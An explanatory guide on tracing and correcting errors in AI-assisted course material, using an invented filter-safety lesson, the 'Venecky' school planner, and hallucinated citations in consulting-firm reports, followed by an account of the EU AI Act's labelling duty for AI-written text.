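An index makes it much easier to find every copy of a claim. Each claim gets a permanent number, as the source passages do, and the index lists every item that uses the claim. The index will miss text that someone retyped by hand, so the producer should also search for the claim's words and figures, including both "five hours" and "5 hours" and the equivalents in each translation.

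A note on the lesson page won't reach people who have finished the course and may be acting on the error at work. They need an email or a message through their employer. If the error was in an answer key, the producer also has to mark the quizzes again.

### If the laboratory withdraws report B

Suppose the subject reviewer settled the conflict over filter life before release by asking the manufacturer. The manufacturer's written reply, document R, joined the source set, and the lesson now reads:

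> According to the manufacturer, type P filters last up to 8 hours in dry dust [A-0214]. In humid air, replace them after 4 hours [R-0003]. In a laboratory test in humid air, type P filters failed after 5 hours [B-0037].

Two months later, the laboratory withdraws report B because its humidity sensor was faulty. The last sentence still matches the stored copy of the report, so an automatic checker would continue to pass it.

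Deleting that sentence isn't enough, because the advice to replace the filters after 4 hours has lost its support too. According to document R, the manufacturer based the 4-hour figure on report B. The withdrawal also doesn't show that the filters last longer than 5 hours in humid air. If the air in the test was drier than the sensor indicated, they might fail sooner.

| Step | What the producer does |
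|---|---|
| Limit the harm | Puts a warning at the top of lesson 4 the same day |
| Reproduce | Confirms that the laboratory has withdrawn the whole report, and finds the sentences in the released lesson |
| Trace | Finds no drafting error, since the laboratory withdrew the report after the last status check. The source register shows that R relies on B |
| Find copies | The index lists a quiz question, a slide, a podcast and a Spanish translation. A text search also finds "4 hours" on a summary card in lesson 12 |
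| Fix | Removes both humid-air figures everywhere, removes the quiz question and records the podcast again |
| Notify | Emails everyone who has opened lesson 4 or lesson 12 |
| Record | Notes the cause, adds summary cards to the index and schedules monthly status checks for safety sources |

The subject reviewer then has to decide what the lesson should say about humid air. A cautious choice is "There is currently no reliable figure for humid air. Do not use type P filters there until we send you one." This is the reviewer's own instruction, so the lesson should attribute it to the reviewer, not manual A.

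The email to learners could read:

> Lesson 4 told you to replace type P filters after 4 hours in humid air. The laboratory has withdrawn the test behind this figure. Do not use type P filters in humid air until we send you a new figure.

Report B stays in the archive, marked as withdrawn, so that a later reviewer can see what the old lesson was based on. The drafting software can no longer read it. The source set gets a new version number, and the conflict over filter life is unresolved again.

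### The "Venecky" planner

In August 2026, pupils at Farnsley Middle School in Louisville, Kentucky, received planners with a map of the United States that labeled their state "Venecky". According to WDRB's *'Venecky' instead of Kentucky* (2026), a pupil noticed the error after one day of school. His mother, Stacey Morris, also found a distorted periodic table and unreadable phases of the moon. She emailed the principal on the first day of school and says she never got a reply.

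After the television station asked the district about the planners, the district's communications officer spoke to the school. The same day, administrators warned teachers of a "LOT of mistakes" on pages 19 through 36 and told them to have pupils tear out those pages and leave them at school. The principal emailed parents about "inaccurate information".

The planner looks like it was made with an AI image generator, but as of August 15 the district had not confirmed whether anyone had used AI, according to Salon's *Welcome to Venecky?* (2026). WDRB's *New records show Farnsley Middle School designed seemingly AI-generated agenda* describes records showing that the school designed the planner and the district printed it, at a cost of more than $3,000. Only three schools in the district printed their own planners, while the others used an outside vendor.

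More than a week after the first report, the district said in a statement that the problem was an "isolated incident". It said the faulty pages were supplemental and the problem did not involve its process for instructional materials. That may explain how the pages got through, and it is a good reason to give extra pages, posters and handouts the same review as lessons. The district said the school had begun reviewing how the content got into the planner, but it did not tell WDRB who had designed the planner or whether parents would get back the $10 they had each paid.

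Tearing out the pages was a quick way to stop pupils from using them. But this case is weak evidence that learners will catch errors in a lesson, because any pupil in Kentucky can tell that "Venecky" is wrong, while "Type P filters protect you for 8 hours" looks normal to someone who has never read the manual.

### Reports from KPMG and PwC

Outsiders also found the errors in two cases from consulting. GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, examined an October 2025 KPMG report on how businesses use AI agents. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* reports that only five of its 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources. GPTZero called the other 40 titles fake, but some of those sources may be real, because The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies* describes most of the citations as loose paraphrases.

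GPTZero benefits from publicity about such cases, but the organizations that KPMG wrote about provide stronger evidence. Four of them, including the bank UBS and the UK's National Health Service, told the *Financial Times* that KPMG had described their use of AI incorrectly, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. KPMG removed the report from its websites and began an internal review, according to People Matters. By then, the report had been public for about eight months.

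KPMG could have caught these errors by sending each organization the passage about it before publication. A course producer can do the same with a filter's manufacturer, although the manufacturer may also ask for changes that suit its own interests.

A document's claims remain in the texts that repeated them even after the document is removed. The Decoder quotes GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, on "secondary hallucinations", errors that people and AI systems repeat because they trust the firm that published them. A producer who withdraws a lesson should therefore leave a notice at the same address, so that anyone who follows an old link learns what was wrong.

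GPTZero flagged at least four reports by PwC's Middle East firm, published between 2024 and 2026, according to TechSpot's *PwC just got caught trying to pass AI slop as authentic research*. One report cited an article as its source for a PwC survey of chief executives, but the article didn't mention the survey. Another relied on a teenager's blog post for a story about the bank JPMorgan, and a third cited an air quality study that nobody could find in any journal. One link contained a tag showing that it came from ChatGPT, which suggests that someone used ChatGPT to find the source but doesn't show who or what wrote the report.

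PwC Middle East said it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations". That is the right correction for a misattribution, where the claim is sound and only the source is wrong. GPTZero's analyst accepted that one claim, that human error causes 90% of road accidents, was not made up, although the report cited different studies for it in different places. But if nobody can find the cited study, the firm first has to establish whether the claim is true. Searching for a new citation to fit the old sentence could make an unsupported claim look more reliable.

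AB magazine, published by the accountancy body ACCA, lists other corrections by large firms. Deloitte submitted amended versions of two reports, and EY Canada recalled a report after an investigation found that up to 60% of its references were hallucinated. The EY report also contradicted itself. Its summary valued the whole market for loyalty points at over $200 billion, with 30 to 50% of the points unused, but later pages valued the unused points alone at over $200 billion. A producer can find this kind of error without consulting sources by having software list every figure a lesson gives for the same quantity.

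### Telling readers that AI wrote the text

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required organizations to label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The label isn't required if people have reviewed the text and a person or organization takes editorial responsibility for it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these terms. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

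- *Published* text is available to a fairly large and open-ended group of readers, whether or not they pay. Text on a company's internal network doesn't count.
- *Matters of public interest* include public health, consumer safety and scientific developments that may be relevant to public debate.
- *Human review* means that people with relevant knowledge deliberately examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check its facts. A spelling check, an automated review or a quick approval is not enough.
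- *Editorial responsibility* means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The name and contact details of whoever holds it should be easy for the public to find.

The duty probably applies if the producer sells the dust course openly in the EU, unless the course meets the exception. It probably doesn't apply if an employer offers the course only to its own staff. It's less clear whether the duty applies to a course for one school class, since the Commission's examples for this duty don't include schools or courses. The duty also covers producers outside the EU if they intend people in the EU to use the text.

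The invented course would probably qualify for the exception, because a subject reviewer reads every lesson and a named person signs it. The guidelines don't specify what share of the facts someone has to check, so a producer who checks only a sample can't be certain of qualifying and could add a label as an easy precaution.

According to the European Commission, the exception no longer applies if an AI system makes a substantive change after the human review, and a correction can be such a change. If the laboratory withdraws report B and a model rewrites the sentences about humid air, someone has to review the new text or the lesson needs a label. The same probably applies to a new AI translation that nobody has checked.

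The label has to be clear to readers at the start of the text, without special tools. A line in the terms of use is not enough. AI-written text published before August 2 doesn't need a label, but text published on or after that date does, even if the model wrote it earlier. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

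The exception for human review covers only text. A deepfake needs disclosure even after review, so a video lesson that imitates a real instructor's face or voice may need a label.

Companies that provide AI systems have a separate duty to put machine-readable marks in the output. Providers of systems on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026, to comply. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark text from its Claude models. Readers can't see the marks without software, so the marks don't replace the producer's label.

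Other rules may call for disclosure even when the EU's exception applies, as ACCME's guidance does for accredited medical courses.
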